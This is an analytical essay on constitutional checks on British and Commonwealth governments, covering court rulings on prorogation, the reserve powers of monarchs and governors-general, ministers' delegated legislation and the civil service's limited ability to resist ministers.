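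The court identified a legal limit on the Crown's power to prorogue Parliament, although "identified" understates how new the ruling was, since no earlier court had applied this limit to prorogation. It did not enforce a convention about how long a prorogation may last, because no such convention existed. Nor did it order ministers to answer questions, which is the duty that the convention of ministerial accountability imposes on them.

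Finnis's argument is stronger on accountability than on sovereignty. Ministers' duty to answer to Parliament did develop mainly as a convention, and the judges gave it legal weight. But parliamentary sovereignty is a legal doctrine, and the argument that ministers cannot use the prerogative to defeat it does not depend on the principle of accountability. Ekins's reply is also weaker than it looks, because a prime minister could advise a prorogation that took effect at once, leaving MPs no chance to respond.

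The critics have a better argument against the test itself. Once a court asks whether a prime minister had a good enough reason for closing Parliament for five weeks, it seems to be judging how he used the power as well as how far the power extends. The English judges' worry about standards then applies again, particularly to shorter prorogations. This case was fairly easy because the government had not explained the length of the suspension at all.

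### What Parliament did next

The *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* abolished fixed parliamentary terms and returned the power to call elections to the Crown, in practice the prime minister. It also bars courts from questioning the use of that power, any decision about it, or the power's "limits or extent". That phrase is aimed at the 2019 reasoning that judges always decide the limits of a prerogative power. The clause also covers the "purported" use of the power, which makes it harder for a court to hold that an unlawful decision was never a real decision and so falls outside the clause.

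The clause applies to dissolving and calling Parliament but not to prorogation, so the Supreme Court's test remains law. However, Parliament dissolves 25 working days before an election, which is about five weeks. A prime minister in Johnson's position could now ask for an election and close Parliament for as long as he tried to in 2019, without a vote by MPs. Unlike in a prorogation, convention limits what a government does during an election campaign, and voters can remove it at the end.

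### The Canadian sequel

Canada had a similar case in 2025. On 6 January Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister once the Liberal Party had chosen a new leader, and that the governor-general had agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Donald Trump was threatening a 25% tariff on Canadian goods. Three opposition parties, which together held a majority, had promised to vote against the government as soon as they could. Holidays and planned breaks already took up part of the eleven-week prorogation, so MPs would lose only about five weeks of sittings.

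Two citizens relied on the British ruling to challenge the prorogation of Canada's Parliament. In *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), Chief Justice Paul Crampton of the Federal Court rejected the government's claim that judges had no role. Canada's Charter of Rights requires Parliament to sit at least once every twelve months, but he did not accept that this was the only legal limit on prorogation.

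Even so, he declined to adopt the British test. Canada has a written constitution, and its Supreme Court has restricted unwritten principles mainly to interpreting the text and filling gaps in it. He regarded responsible government, the closest Canadian equivalent of parliamentary accountability, as largely a matter of convention, so it could do little to limit the prime minister's powers in law. The facts were also weaker than in the British case, because Parliament faced no deadline for acting on the tariffs and no statute gave it a particular role in responding to them.

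The applicants could not prove that the prorogation had prevented a vote of no confidence either. Crampton would not treat party leaders' public promises as evidence of how the House would vote, and MPs had defeated a no-confidence motion by 180 votes to 152 in December. This approach was cautious, because one of the parties had announced its change of position after that vote. The legal blog post *(Pro)Rogue-ish* (Double Aspect, 2025) supports the result but says the prorogation had "in all likelihood" prevented such a vote.

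The case is unfinished. In April 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal held in *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)* (Mactavish, 2026) that the dispute was moot because an election had since produced a new Parliament, but it agreed to hear the appeal anyway, on a date to be set. Canadian prorogations last about 40 days on average, so they are usually over before an appeal court can consider them. To succeed, a challenge would need to move as fast as the British one, which took less than four weeks from Miller's claim to the final ruling.

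### What the ruling cannot do against a majority

A government that controls the Commons seldom needs a long prorogation. It can win a vote for a longer recess, which no court can question because such votes are proceedings in Parliament. It can also keep Parliament open but leave little time for debate. On 30 December 2020, when Johnson had a majority of about 80, both houses passed the bill that put his trade agreement with the EU into law in a single day. The agreement took effect the next day. The deadline was real and Labour voted for the bill, but MPs had far less time to examine the final terms than the Supreme Court's ruling had preserved for them in 2019.

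A majority could also extend the 2022 clause to cover prorogation, or pass an Act that let ministers prorogue for as long as they liked. The Lords might delay such a bill, but once it passed, judges would find it hard to resist a clear Act because they had based their ruling on parliamentary sovereignty.

The ruling would help most if a prime minister were losing control of his own MPs and wanted to suspend Parliament before they could vote against him. But since 2022 he could instead ask for a dissolution, which only the monarch could refuse.

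## Can a monarch or governor-general stop a government?

A monarch or governor-general can legally refuse a prime minister's request for an election and can dismiss the government. These reserve powers have sometimes decided who governed when Parliament was divided. They are much less useful against a government with a secure majority, because no replacement could win votes in the elected house. British monarchs take such care to stay out of politics that most of the evidence comes from Australia and Canada, where governors-general act on the monarch's behalf.

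### Which powers are still usable?

The standard work on the subject is *The Veiled Sceptre* (2018) by Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Sydney. The table shows how much of each power remains at the national level.

| Power | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a prime minister | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Dismiss a prime minister | Exists in law; last use 1834 | Exists in law; no use | Exists in law; used in 1975, scope disputed | Exists in law; no use |
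| Refuse a dissolution | Accepted in exceptional cases; no known modern refusal | Accepted in exceptional cases; last refusal 1926 | Accepted in exceptional cases; last refusal 1909 | Accepted in exceptional cases; no modern refusal |
| Refuse a prorogation | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Withhold assent against ministers' advice | Obsolete; last refusal 1708 | Obsolete | Obsolete | Obsolete |

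A monarch or governor-general has little choice in appointing a prime minister when one party has a majority, as Labour did when Burnham replaced Starmer. If no party has a majority, politicians should first reach an agreement among themselves, as New Zealand's parties were trying to do in December 2026.

A different problem is whether ministers could ask the monarch to veto a bill that Parliament had passed against their wishes. The question became pressing in 2019, when MPs were legislating to delay Brexit. *Crowned Encyclopedia*, Lagassé's (2020) review of Twomey's book, reports that Twomey thinks the monarch gives royal assent on ministers' advice, so ministers might advise against it. Jeff King of University College London argued that the monarch acts on the advice of the two houses. Johnson's government never gave such advice. On Twomey's view, a government that had lost control of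 the Commons could use the veto, which looks like a check on ministers, against Parliament.

In her *Author Interview* about the book, Twomey describes conventions as bridges between the reserve powers and the principles those powers should serve, such as representative government and the rule of law. On this view, a governor-general should ask what a convention is for before deciding whether it applies, rather than treat past cases as binding rules. This is sensible, but principles can conflict, as they did in Australia in 1975.

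### The dismissal of Gough Whitlam

Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives, but the opposition controlled the Senate. When two Labor Senate seats fell vacant in 1975, the state governments of New South Wales and Queensland broke a convention by refusing to appoint the party's nominees. New South Wales chose an independent and Queensland chose a Labor member who opposed Whitlam, which helped the opposition gain control. On 16 October the Senate deferred the supply bills, which fund the government's ordinary services. Malcolm Fraser, the opposition leader, wanted a general election. Whitlam refused to call one and proposed an election for half the Senate, which was due anyway.

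The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, could have waited, since the government had enough money to last until about the end of November. He could also have warned Whitlam to call a general election or be dismissed, or let him hold the half-Senate election. Kerr rejected the half-Senate election because it might not end the deadlock, and he thought the government's plans for paying its bills without supply were inadequate.

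On 11 November Whitlam went to Government House to ask for his half-Senate election. At about 1 pm Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal. Fraser was already waiting in another room, and Kerr made him prime minister on condition that he obtained supply, called an election and started no new policies before it. Labor senators who had not heard the news helped to pass the money bills that afternoon. The House of Representatives then voted no confidence in Fraser and asked Kerr to bring Whitlam back.

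The Speaker went to tell Kerr about that vote, but Kerr did not receive him until the dissolution was under way. Kerr's secretary read the order on the steps of Parliament House at 4.45 pm, according to *Kerr’s Proclamation Dissolving Parliament* (1975). Kerr could legally dissolve both houses because the Senate had repeatedly blocked other bills of Whitlam's, so Fraser relied on his own party's obstruction to get the election. In December Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House.

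### Was Kerr right?

Kerr (1975), in *Statement by the Governor-General*, argued that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must resign or advise an election, and that a governor-general must dismiss one who does neither. The Australian constitution let the Senate refuse supply, and he thought no convention could override that power. Twomey's evidence to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act (*Oral evidence*, 2021) gives him some support. She said a monarch may replace a government whose money is about to run out, and cited cases from the state of Victoria in the 1940s and 1950s. Kerr's defenders can add that he handed the decision to the voters, who rejected Whitlam decisively.

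Critics reply that a prime minister answers to the lower house, whose confidence Whitlam never lost. Kerr said that in Australia, as in Britain, a prime minister who cannot get supply must resign or call an election. But in Britain the Commons controls both supply and the government's survival, while in Australia Whitlam could not get supply even though he had the confidence of the House. Kerr treated the lack of supply as decisive and ignored the House's vote against Fraser, who could get supply. The election showed that voters wanted Fraser to govern, but not necessarily that they approved of how he had come to office.

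Kerr's secrecy is harder to defend than his reading of the constitution. He consulted the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, and another High Court judge, Sir Anthony Mason, whose role remained secret until 2012. Yet he gave Whitlam no warning. The historian Jenny Hocking went to court to obtain Kerr's correspondence with Buckingham Palace, and the National Archives of Australia released all 212 letters in July 2020. *The Palace letters case* (Hocking, 2021) uses the letters to argue that the Palace encouraged Kerr.

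The letters show that Kerr told Prince Charles in September 1975 that he was considering dismissing Whitlam and feared Whitlam might have him removed first. The Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, replied that she would "take most unkindly" to a request to remove Kerr. On 5 November Charteris wrote that if Kerr did what the constitution dictated, "you cannot possibly do the Monarchy any avoidable harm".

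Hocking is right that this was more than polite acknowledgement. But Charteris also told Kerr that if Whitlam advised the Queen to remove Kerr, she would in the end have to do so. InDaily's *Kerr told Queen about potential for Whitlam dismissal* (2020) reports that Kerr wrote after the dismissal that he had not told the Palace in advance because it was "better for Her Majesty not to know". The Palace has denied playing any part in the decision. The letters contradict the idea that the Palace stayed out of the discussion, but they do not show that it ordered the dismissal or knew when it would happen.

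Kerr's fear of removal also explains some of the secrecy. A fair warning would have given Whitlam time to ask for a new governor-general. Anyone in Kerr's position has to choose between treating the prime minister fairly and keeping the power to act.

### Canada in 1926 and 2008

In June 1926 the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, led a minority government that faced defeat in the Commons over a customs scandal. He asked the governor-general, Lord Byng, for an election. Byng refused because the Conservative leader, Arthur Meighen, seemed able to govern without one. King resigned and Meighen took office, but Meighen lost a Commons vote within days and Byng had to grant him an election. King campaigned against Byng's refusal and won. Byng had reasonable grounds to refuse, since the last election was only eight months earlier, but he misjudged whether Meighen could survive.

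In 2017, the premier of British Columbia, Christy Clark, lost a confidence vote weeks after an election and asked for a new election. The lieutenant-governor refused and appointed the opposition leader, who had a written agreement with the Greens and governed for three years. Lagassé told the Joint Committee that refusing a dissolution becomes much harder without a clear alternative government.

In 2008, Canada's opposition parties tried to present the governor-general, Michaëlle Jean, with an alternative government. The Liberals and New Democrats agreed to form a coalition with support from the Bloc Québécois, and planned to defeat Stephen Harper's minority Conservative government in a confidence vote on 8 December. On 4 December, Harper asked Jean to prorogue Parliament until late January. She agreed after meeting him for more than two hours. The coalition fell apart during the break, and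 Harper's government survived.

Jean let Harper avoid the vote that should have settled whether he could stay. Her supporters can say that he had not yet lost a confidence vote, that the suspension was fairly short and that he had to face MPs when it ended. They can also say that a coalition unable to last seven weeks would have governed badly, but the delay gave Harper time to campaign against it. Lagassé finds hardly any clear precedents for refusing a prorogation, so a refusal would have been a bigger step than Byng's. A later governor-general also granted Justin Trudeau's request in January 2025, despite the opposition's threat to bring down his government.

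### When could a British monarch refuse an election?

The best-known British guidance comes from a letter to *The Times*. Labour had won a majority of only five in February 1950, and people wondered whether George VI would have to grant Clement Attlee a second election if he asked for one. The king's private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, wrote under the name "Senex" that a prime minister "may ask—not demand" a dissolution, as Royal Central quotes him. No wise monarch would refuse, he added, unless satisfied on three points:

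1. The existing Parliament was still "vital, viable, and capable of doing its job".
2. An election would damage the national economy.
3. Another prime minister could govern for a reasonable time with a working majority.

Lascelles required all three conditions to be met before a monarch could refuse an election. The Institute for Government's *Calling a general election* lists them as alternatives, which would make refusal much easier to justify. Twomey gives different grounds for refusal: an election has just taken place, supply would run out during the campaign, or a new majority has formed at a time when an election would be harmful.

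The *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* revived the monarch's power to refuse a dissolution, which fixed terms had removed. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliament Act Report* (2021), ministers agreed to say that a prime minister "requests" a dissolution rather than "advises" one, because a monarch has to follow advice. They also accepted that the monarch could refuse in some circumstances, but would not list them. The Joint Committee had suggested one example, where a prime minister loses a majority at an election and asks for another before anyone else can try to form a government.

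Peers wanted to require a vote by MPs before any early dissolution, but the Commons rejected this in March 2022. The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 also tries to stop courts from reviewing dissolution decisions. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Bill* (2021) warned that a prime minister might abuse the power if judges could not enforce its limits. The monarch is therefore the only person who can legally refuse a prime minister's request for a dissolution.

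A prime minister whose party wants a new leader would be a hard case. Suppose Starmer had asked for an election in the summer of 2026 to stop Labour choosing Burnham. Parliament was only two years old and Burnham could command a majority, so Lascelles's first and third conditions for refusing would have been met, though the second was arguable. But Starmer had not lost a confidence vote in the Commons, and Lagassé says it is disputed whether the Crown can refuse a prime minister in that position. The Institute for Government thinks a monarch might feel obliged to grant the election.

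### How much protection does this give?

Lord Grocott, a Labour peer on the Joint Committee, argued that a monarch's refusal to dissolve Parliament had become almost as unlikely as a royal veto on a bill. He said it was hard to imagine a more political act than a hereditary monarch stopping an elected politician from consulting the voters. Twomey replied that refusals need not be public. A monarch can ask whether a request is wise, and the prime minister may then drop it. Scholars believed that George V granted dissolutions automatically, until a biography revealed that he had seriously considered refusing one.

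The absence of public refusals does not prove that the monarch's power to refuse has lapsed, because a private hint may have deterred a prime minister from asking. Conversations between monarchs and prime ministers are secret, so it does not prove that such hints work either. A hint can only restrain a prime minister who would be embarrassed by a refusal or who thinks the monarch would refuse. In 2019 Boris Johnson asked for a five-week prorogation of Parliament, and the Queen granted it.

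A prime minister cannot have a monarch replaced, but British monarchs are especially reluctant to risk a public dispute. Governors-general have been more willing to act, though the prime minister can usually have them removed. Both normally rely on ministers for information and may have only hours to decide. In 1975, Australia's governor-general, Sir John Kerr, sought legal advice from High Court judges instead, which drew them into a political dispute.

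If the monarch refused an election, a government with a loyal majority could still pass the laws it wanted. If the monarch dismissed that government, the Commons could vote down the new prime minister the same day. The Australian prime minister Gough Whitlam lost office despite his majority in the lower house because an elected Senate could block his government's funding, which the House of Lords cannot do.

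There is one precedent for removing a majority government that breaks the law. In 1932 the governor of New South Wales, Sir Philip Game, dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, for ordering officials to withhold money against federal law. Unlike Kerr, Game first gave Lang a chance to withdraw the order. Lang had a majority in the state's lower house but could not change the federal law he was breaking. A British government with a majority could ask Parliament to change the law first, which would remove the monarch's clearest reason to act.

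## How much law can ministers make without Parliament?

British ministers make several hundred sets of regulations a year under powers Parliament has given them, so a government that wants to change the law often doesn't need a new Act. Parliament can accept or reject most of these regulations but cannot amend them, and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979. Courts can quash regulations only if they exceed the limits written in the Act, and some recent Acts set very few.

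### One instrument from draft to law

Most delegated legislation takes the form of statutory instruments, usually called regulations, orders or rules. The Act that grants the power, known as the parent Act, determines how much say Parliament gets. The counts in the table come from Matthew England's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (2024) and cover the six months to May 2024.

| Procedure | When does it become law? | What can Parliament do? | Instruments |
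|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | When the minister signs it | Either house can annul it within 40 days | 270 |
| Draft affirmative | When the minister signs it, after both houses have approved a draft | Either house can refuse approval | 136 |
| Made affirmative | When the minister signs it | It lapses unless both houses approve it, usually within 28 or 40 days | 7 |

Instruments on tax and public spending usually go to the Commons alone. A few others follow rarer procedures or need no vote at all.

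The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure" such as railways and power stations, with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. The Act also lets the home secretary add to the list by regulation. A power to amend an Act without passing another one is called a Henry VIII clause, after the king whose proclamations Parliament gave the force of law in 1539. In 2025 the Home Office used this power, through a draft affirmative instrument, to add the life sciences, which covers drug factories and laboratories that test on animals.

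According to a University of Exeter library guide, a department's lawyers normally draft an instrument, often after consulting the people it affects. Lawyers for the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, a committee of MPs and peers, usually look at affirmative drafts before ministers present them to Parliament. The joint committee checks whether an instrument is lawful and clear but may not comment on the policy, which a separate Lords committee does.

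In the Commons, the debate usually takes place in a committee of 16 to 18 MPs, whom the whips in effect choose. The debate can last no more than 90 minutes, according to a Hansard Society guide. The committee cannot block the instrument and only reports that it has considered it. The whole house then votes without further debate. MPs voting on the life sciences regulations had to protect both vaccine factories and animal laboratories or neither. They approved the regulations in January 2026, and peers did so on 4 February, according to UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative Instrument approved*. The home secretary could then sign them into law.

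Very few Acts let Parliament amend the statutory instruments made under them. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers the most serious emergencies, does allow this, so MPs would have more control over emergency regulations made under it than over ordinary regulations.

Ministers have to do even less under the negative procedure. By convention, they present the instrument at least 21 days before it takes effect, and England found that 17 instruments had broken this rule in six months. MPs can object, but the government controls the Commons timetable and can decline to schedule a debate. In January 2023 ministers used an order to stop a Scottish bill on gender recognition from becoming law. Fowler (2023) points out in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* that the Commons never debated the order.

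### How closely does Parliament look?

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 parliamentary session, or roughly 750 a year, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. That figure excludes many local and temporary orders, such as bans on flying over a particular place. Totals that include local orders can mislead. The National Archives counted 2,781 UK instruments in 2014 and 652 in 2016, a drop so sudden that it probably reflects a change in how officials made or recorded minor orders.

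The volume of text is harder to measure. A peer and former Treasury minister told the Lords that the standard tax handbooks had grown from 1,626 pages in 1976 to 23,185 in 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *UK Constitution*). Those books contain Acts as well as regulations, so their length doesn't show how much tax law ministers made.

MPs spend little time debating these instruments. In the six months that England studied, the Commons debated six in its main chamber and 154 in committees. The Lords, where the government doesn't control the timetable, debated 37 in its chamber. Even the most important instruments can pass quickly. In 2023 Rishi Sunak complained that the Commons had debated the latest carbon budget, which set a legal limit on the country's emissions, for just 17 minutes. The Hansard Society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* replied that the next one would be debated just as briefly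 unless Parliament changed its procedures.

Parliament almost never rejects an instrument. The same peer said that it had turned down 17 out of more than 100,000, a count that appears to start around 1950. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021) found that between 1968 and 2021 the Lords had defeated the government on only five instruments, rejecting four and delaying one. These counts may miss some of Parliament's restraint on ministers, who can withdraw an instrument that meets opposition. But in England's six months they withdrew only seven, and brought six of them back.

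The joint committee catches more problems than parliamentary votes do. It reported to Parliament 138 of the 1,324 instruments it examined, 49 of them for defective drafting and 21 because it doubted that the minister had the power to make them. All but one had followed the negative procedure or none. The committee's lawyers routinely see affirmative drafts in advance, which suggests that an early legal check prevents many mistakes, though it does not stop unwise policies that are lawful and well drafted.

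### The tax credits vote

The Lords' most important recent use of their veto came in 2015, when David Cameron's Conservative government tried to cut tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families, through regulations rather than a bill. The Commons approved the regulations. *Democracy Denied* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, records that on 26 October peers voted by 310 to 99 against rejecting them outright, but then voted twice to delay them, by 307 to 277 and by 289 to 272. One motion required the government to respond to an analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, and the other also required at least three years' protection for existing claimants. A month later the chancellor, George Osborne, abandoned the cuts.

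Peers could do this because the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons overrule them on bills, do not cover delegated legislation. If Osborne had put the cuts in a money bill instead of using delegated legislation, which was quicker, the Lords could have held them up for only a month.

The government asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, how to secure "the decisive role" of the Commons. He set out three options in December 2015:

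- Remove the Lords from the process altogether.
- Have the Lords formally accept that they would leave their veto unused.
- Pass an Act that would let the Lords ask the Commons to think again but give the Commons the last word.

He recommended the last of these. Three Lords committees replied that he had answered the wrong question, because peers had challenged the government rather than the Commons. They were defending their own house's power, and ministers could fairly say that elected MPs had approved the cuts. But those MPs could not have softened the regulations, so their approval meant less than a vote on a bill. A rejection also doesn't have to be final. In 1968 the Lords rejected an order imposing sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, then approved an almost identical one a few weeks later.

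In 2016 the government decided not to legislate, but warned that it might if peers voted down more instruments. Five years later, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee thought "the weight of that warning" remained. So although the Lords have a stronger legal veto over regulations than over bills, they are more reluctant to use it.

### Acts that leave the policy until later

In November 2021 the two Lords committees published their reports together and called for Parliament to take back control of lawmaking. They mainly criticised skeleton bills, which contain so little policy that ministers decide their real effect later by regulation. MPs and peers can amend these bills, but they can only accept or reject the regulations that contain most of the policy.

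The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee also objected to what it called disguised legislation, meaning rules that ministers issue as guidance or protocols, often without any vote. It worried about regulations that let ministers give themselves or other bodies further powers to make law. It wanted departments to admit when a bill was a skeleton and justify making it one, and it wanted time to question the minister before the first main debate.

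Neither committee wanted to abolish delegated legislation. Parliament could not debate every change to a benefit rate or food standard as a bill, and ministers sometimes have to act within hours. On 26 March 2020 the health secretary signed regulations that made it a crime to leave home in England without a reasonable excuse. They took effect at once, while Parliament was in recess, and the Commons did not vote on them until May. In 1932 a government committee had already accepted the need for emergency powers, provided they lasted no longer than the emergency.

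The Delegated Powers Committee answers that Parliament can also move fast, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act within a week that same March. But MPs barely had time to read that Act, so a hurried Act may get little more scrutiny than a regulation. The better reply to ministers is that most skeleton bills have nothing to do with emergencies. Officials gave reasons of convenience for leaving the detail to regulations. Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, then head of the office that drafts government bills, told the committees that a bill may leave out the detail because ministers have not settled the policy but have "practical or political" reasons to introduce it. Another senior official said that departments consider regulations because they compete for parliamentary time. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee concluded that a bill without a settled policy must be premature.

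The same committee's next report said the government was still curtailing scrutiny, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers raise concerns over Government curbing of parliamentary scrutiny*. The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) went further than the committees and proposed replacing the whole system. The society would draw a clearer line between what belongs in a bill and what can be left to regulations. It would also replace the temporary Commons committees with permanent ones, whose members could build expertise, and let uncontroversial instruments through more easily so that MPs had time for more important ones.

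This would deal with MPs' lack of time and knowledge, but ministers have little reason to adopt it. The Hansard Society has said that earlier plans, such as a Commons committee to sort through every instrument, stalled because neither party's leadership took them up. An opposition that expects to govern soon also has reason to keep these powers.

### Two Acts of 2025

Labour criticised wide delegated powers in opposition, then took some in government. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, probably the most important recent skeleton Act, lets ministers write the safety rules for most goods sold in Britain, from toys to lithium batteries, create criminal offences to enforce them, and keep British rules in line with the European Union's. Under pressure from peers, ministers accepted a duty to consult and a requirement for Parliament to approve more of the regulations, but they kept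 the central powers. The government's football bill was narrower but had similar gaps. It set up a regulator without defining "English football", as the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee complained in November 2024.

The product safety Act lets ministers decide one product at a time whether to follow EU rules or depart from them, even though this is a major political choice. There is a reasonable case for the Act. Standards change constantly, and many of the rules it covers used to come from Brussels, and the British Parliament could not amend those either.

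Canada's Building Canada Act, passed in June 2025, lets cabinet declare a pipeline, port or mine to be in the national interest. The Act then treats the project as having already met the requirements for the federal approvals it needs, although a minister can attach conditions. Cabinet can also make regulations exempting a project from listed federal laws. Unlike a British minister's use of a Henry VIII clause, which changes the law for everyone, these powers can exempt a single company's project.

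Mark Carney's Liberals did not have a majority and passed the Act with Conservative votes. The opposition used its position to narrow the powers. MPs amended the bill so that Cabinet cannot grant exemptions from several laws, including those on conflicts of interest and elections, or add projects while Parliament is prorogued or dissolved. The power to add projects also expires after five years.

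### "More than minor"

Britain's clearest case of ministers using regulations to get round Parliament concerned the right to protest. The Public Order Act 1986 lets the police restrict a march or assembly if they reasonably believe it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". In early 2023, when climate campaigners were slowing traffic by marching along roads, the Conservative government tried to amend a bill so that "serious" would cover anything "more than minor". The Lords rejected the change.

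The home secretary, Suella Braverman, then made the same change by regulation. She used a Henry VIII clause in a 2022 Act that let her define "serious disruption". Liberty, a civil liberties group, reports that a parliamentary committee found no earlier case of a government using such a power to make a change that Parliament had already rejected in a bill. The Commons approved the regulations. In the Lords, the Green peer Jenny Jones moved to reject them, but Labour peers abstained because of the convention against voting down instruments. They instead supported a "regret motion", which expressed disapproval but had no legal effect. The regulations came into force in June 2023.

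Liberty challenged the regulations in court, and in May 2024 the High Court upheld two of its four grounds, the Law Gazette reported. The court held that Braverman had exceeded her powers and had acted unfairly by consulting police bodies but nobody who represented protesters. The government appealed. After Labour came to power that July, its home secretary, Yvette Cooper, continued the appeal, defending regulations her party had opposed.

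The Home Secretary lost in the Court of Appeal in May 2025. The court relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, according to the summary of *Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). The judges held that a power to define a phrase does not include a power to give it a meaning it cannot naturally bear. "Serious" sets a fairly high threshold and "more than minor" a fairly low one, so defining the first as the second fell outside what the 2022 Act allowed. They also noted that protest is a fundamental right and that courts read Henry VIII powers narrowly when their scope is in doubt.

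But the judges disagreed with the High Court about consultation. They held that Braverman had sought practical advice from the police and had not begun a formal consultation, so she had no duty to hear the other side. Ministers can therefore still prepare such a law with help only from those who will enforce it.

The ruling restored the old threshold, but the police had already applied the new one to protests. The Law Gazette said lawyers might need to review cases urgently. The court did not hold that ministers may never revive a proposal Parliament has rejected, and if the 2022 Act had expressly let them lower the threshold, Liberty would probably have lost on this point. A government with a majority could put "more than minor" into a new Act, and Parliament had accepted very similar words for some new protest offences in 2023. But ministers would have to defend the change in a bill that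 both houses could amend, and they had already failed to do that once.

### Would faster drafting mean more law?

A shortage of drafters has probably limited how much law ministers make, though less than a shortage of parliamentary time has. The best evidence comes from Brexit. In 2022 the government introduced a bill under which thousands of laws inherited from the EU would lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them. Ministers dropped that deadline in May 2023, after officials had spent months working out which laws to keep. The resulting Act still let ministers replace many of these laws with whatever they "considered appropriate", until June 2026. Shortly before the power expired, the government listed 4,351 of 6,925 such laws as unchanged, according to Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers*. Ministers may have been happy with many of them, and businesses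 often wanted stability, but rewriting the rest would have taken a lot of skilled work.

Governments have started to use AI for some of that work. The British government's Incubator for AI has built Lex, a tool that searches legislation and supports legal research and drafting. Other governments plan to go further. The United Arab Emirates said in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. None of this shows that AI can produce a sound statutory instrument without a lawyer. The lawyer also has to decide whether the parent Act gives the minister the power to make the instrument, which Braverman's department got wrong.

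AI might well reduce drafting mistakes. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments reported faults in eight of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments in the last session, and software that checks definitions and cross-references could catch some of these. Parliament's own staff could use it too. But a department that can draft faster can also make more use of the powers it already has, without asking Parliament for new ones. The joint committee would still meet about once a week, and MPs would still have at most 90 minutes to debate an instrument in committee.

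## What restraint does an impartial civil service supply?

British civil servants restrain ministers mainly by warning them and by making them take responsibility in writing. They may refuse an order only if it clearly breaks domestic law, and a government with a majority can ask Parliament to change that law. Hailsham counted the civil service among the things a government controls, and the formal rules largely support him. But ministers need officials to draft regulations, pay out money and deport people. This dependence creates a check, administrative restraint, because officials can question, delay, record, leak or refuse orders. The rules allow British officials to question and record orders, forbid them to delay or leak them, and very rarely let them refuse.

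### From patronage to an Act of Parliament

In the early nineteenth century, ministers and their allies filled many government posts with relatives and supporters. In 1854 Sir Stafford Northcote and Sir Charles Trevelyan recommended competitive exams and promotion on merit instead. Open competition became the normal way into most departments after 1870. Officials kept their jobs when the government changed, and in return they stayed out of party politics. Northcote and Trevelyan also wanted these principles put into law, but no government acted on this for about 150 years, according to the official notes on the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. In the meantime, ministers ran the civil service under the prerogative.

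In 1943 the Court of Appeal held that an official's decision counts in law as the minister's. A wartime ministry had requisitioned a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. An official had signed the order, and the company argued that the responsible minister had never considered it. The court reasoned that ministers have too much to do to decide everything in person. Under this Carltona principle, Parliament can hold the minister to account for the decision, but the official has no separate authority with which to oppose the minister.

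The 1985 trial of Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, tested the limits of officials' loyalty. Ponting believed that ministers were misleading Parliament about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War, and he sent papers about it to a Labour MP, Tam Dalyell. The government prosecuted him under the Official Secrets Act. Ponting argued that he had acted in the interests of the state. The judge told the jury that those interests were what the government of the day said they were, but the jury acquitted him. In 1989 Parliament replaced the section he had been tried under with a narrower law without the defence he had used.

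Two weeks after the verdict, the head of the civil service, Sir Robert Armstrong, issued a memorandum that took the judge's view. He wrote that the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the duly elected Government of the day" (Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament). Officials must give honest advice and must not withhold information or delay a decision because they disagree with it. Once the minister has decided, they must carry out the decision "with precisely the same energy and good will" whatever they think of it. They must not leak information to frustrate a policy.

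The memorandum did not cover what ministers owe officials. A year later, an MP asked Margaret Thatcher to clarify it so that it addressed press briefings during the Westland affair, a Cabinet dispute over a helicopter company. She replied that she saw no need (Hansard (1986)).

Parliament finally legislated with the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, which mandates a code of conduct requiring officials to serve the government "whatever its political complexion" and makes the code part of their terms of employment. The code's four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. The prime minister, as Minister for the Civil Service, can rewrite the code within limits set by the Act.

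### What can an official do about a bad order?

The restraint that an impartial civil service supplies depends on what is wrong with the order. The table combines the Armstrong memorandum, the UK government's *Civil Service code* and a High Court judgment by Chamberlain (2024), *FDA, R (on the application of) v Minister for the Cabinet Office*.

| What is wrong with the order? | What can the official do? | What if the minister insists? |
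|---|---|---|
| It is unwise | Advise against it and keep a record | Carry it out |
| It wastes public money, or the spending is irregular, improper or impractical | The head of the department must ask for a written direction | The minister gives the direction and the official carries it out |
| It conflicts with the code | Complain to a manager, then to the Civil Service Commission | The commission can only recommend a solution, and an official who still cannot comply must resign |
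| It offends the official's conscience | Consult superiors, up to the head of the department | Carry it out or resign |
| It may be unlawful | Take legal advice | Carry it out, because the minister may choose to run the risk |
| It clearly breaks domestic law | Report it and refuse | Go on refusing |
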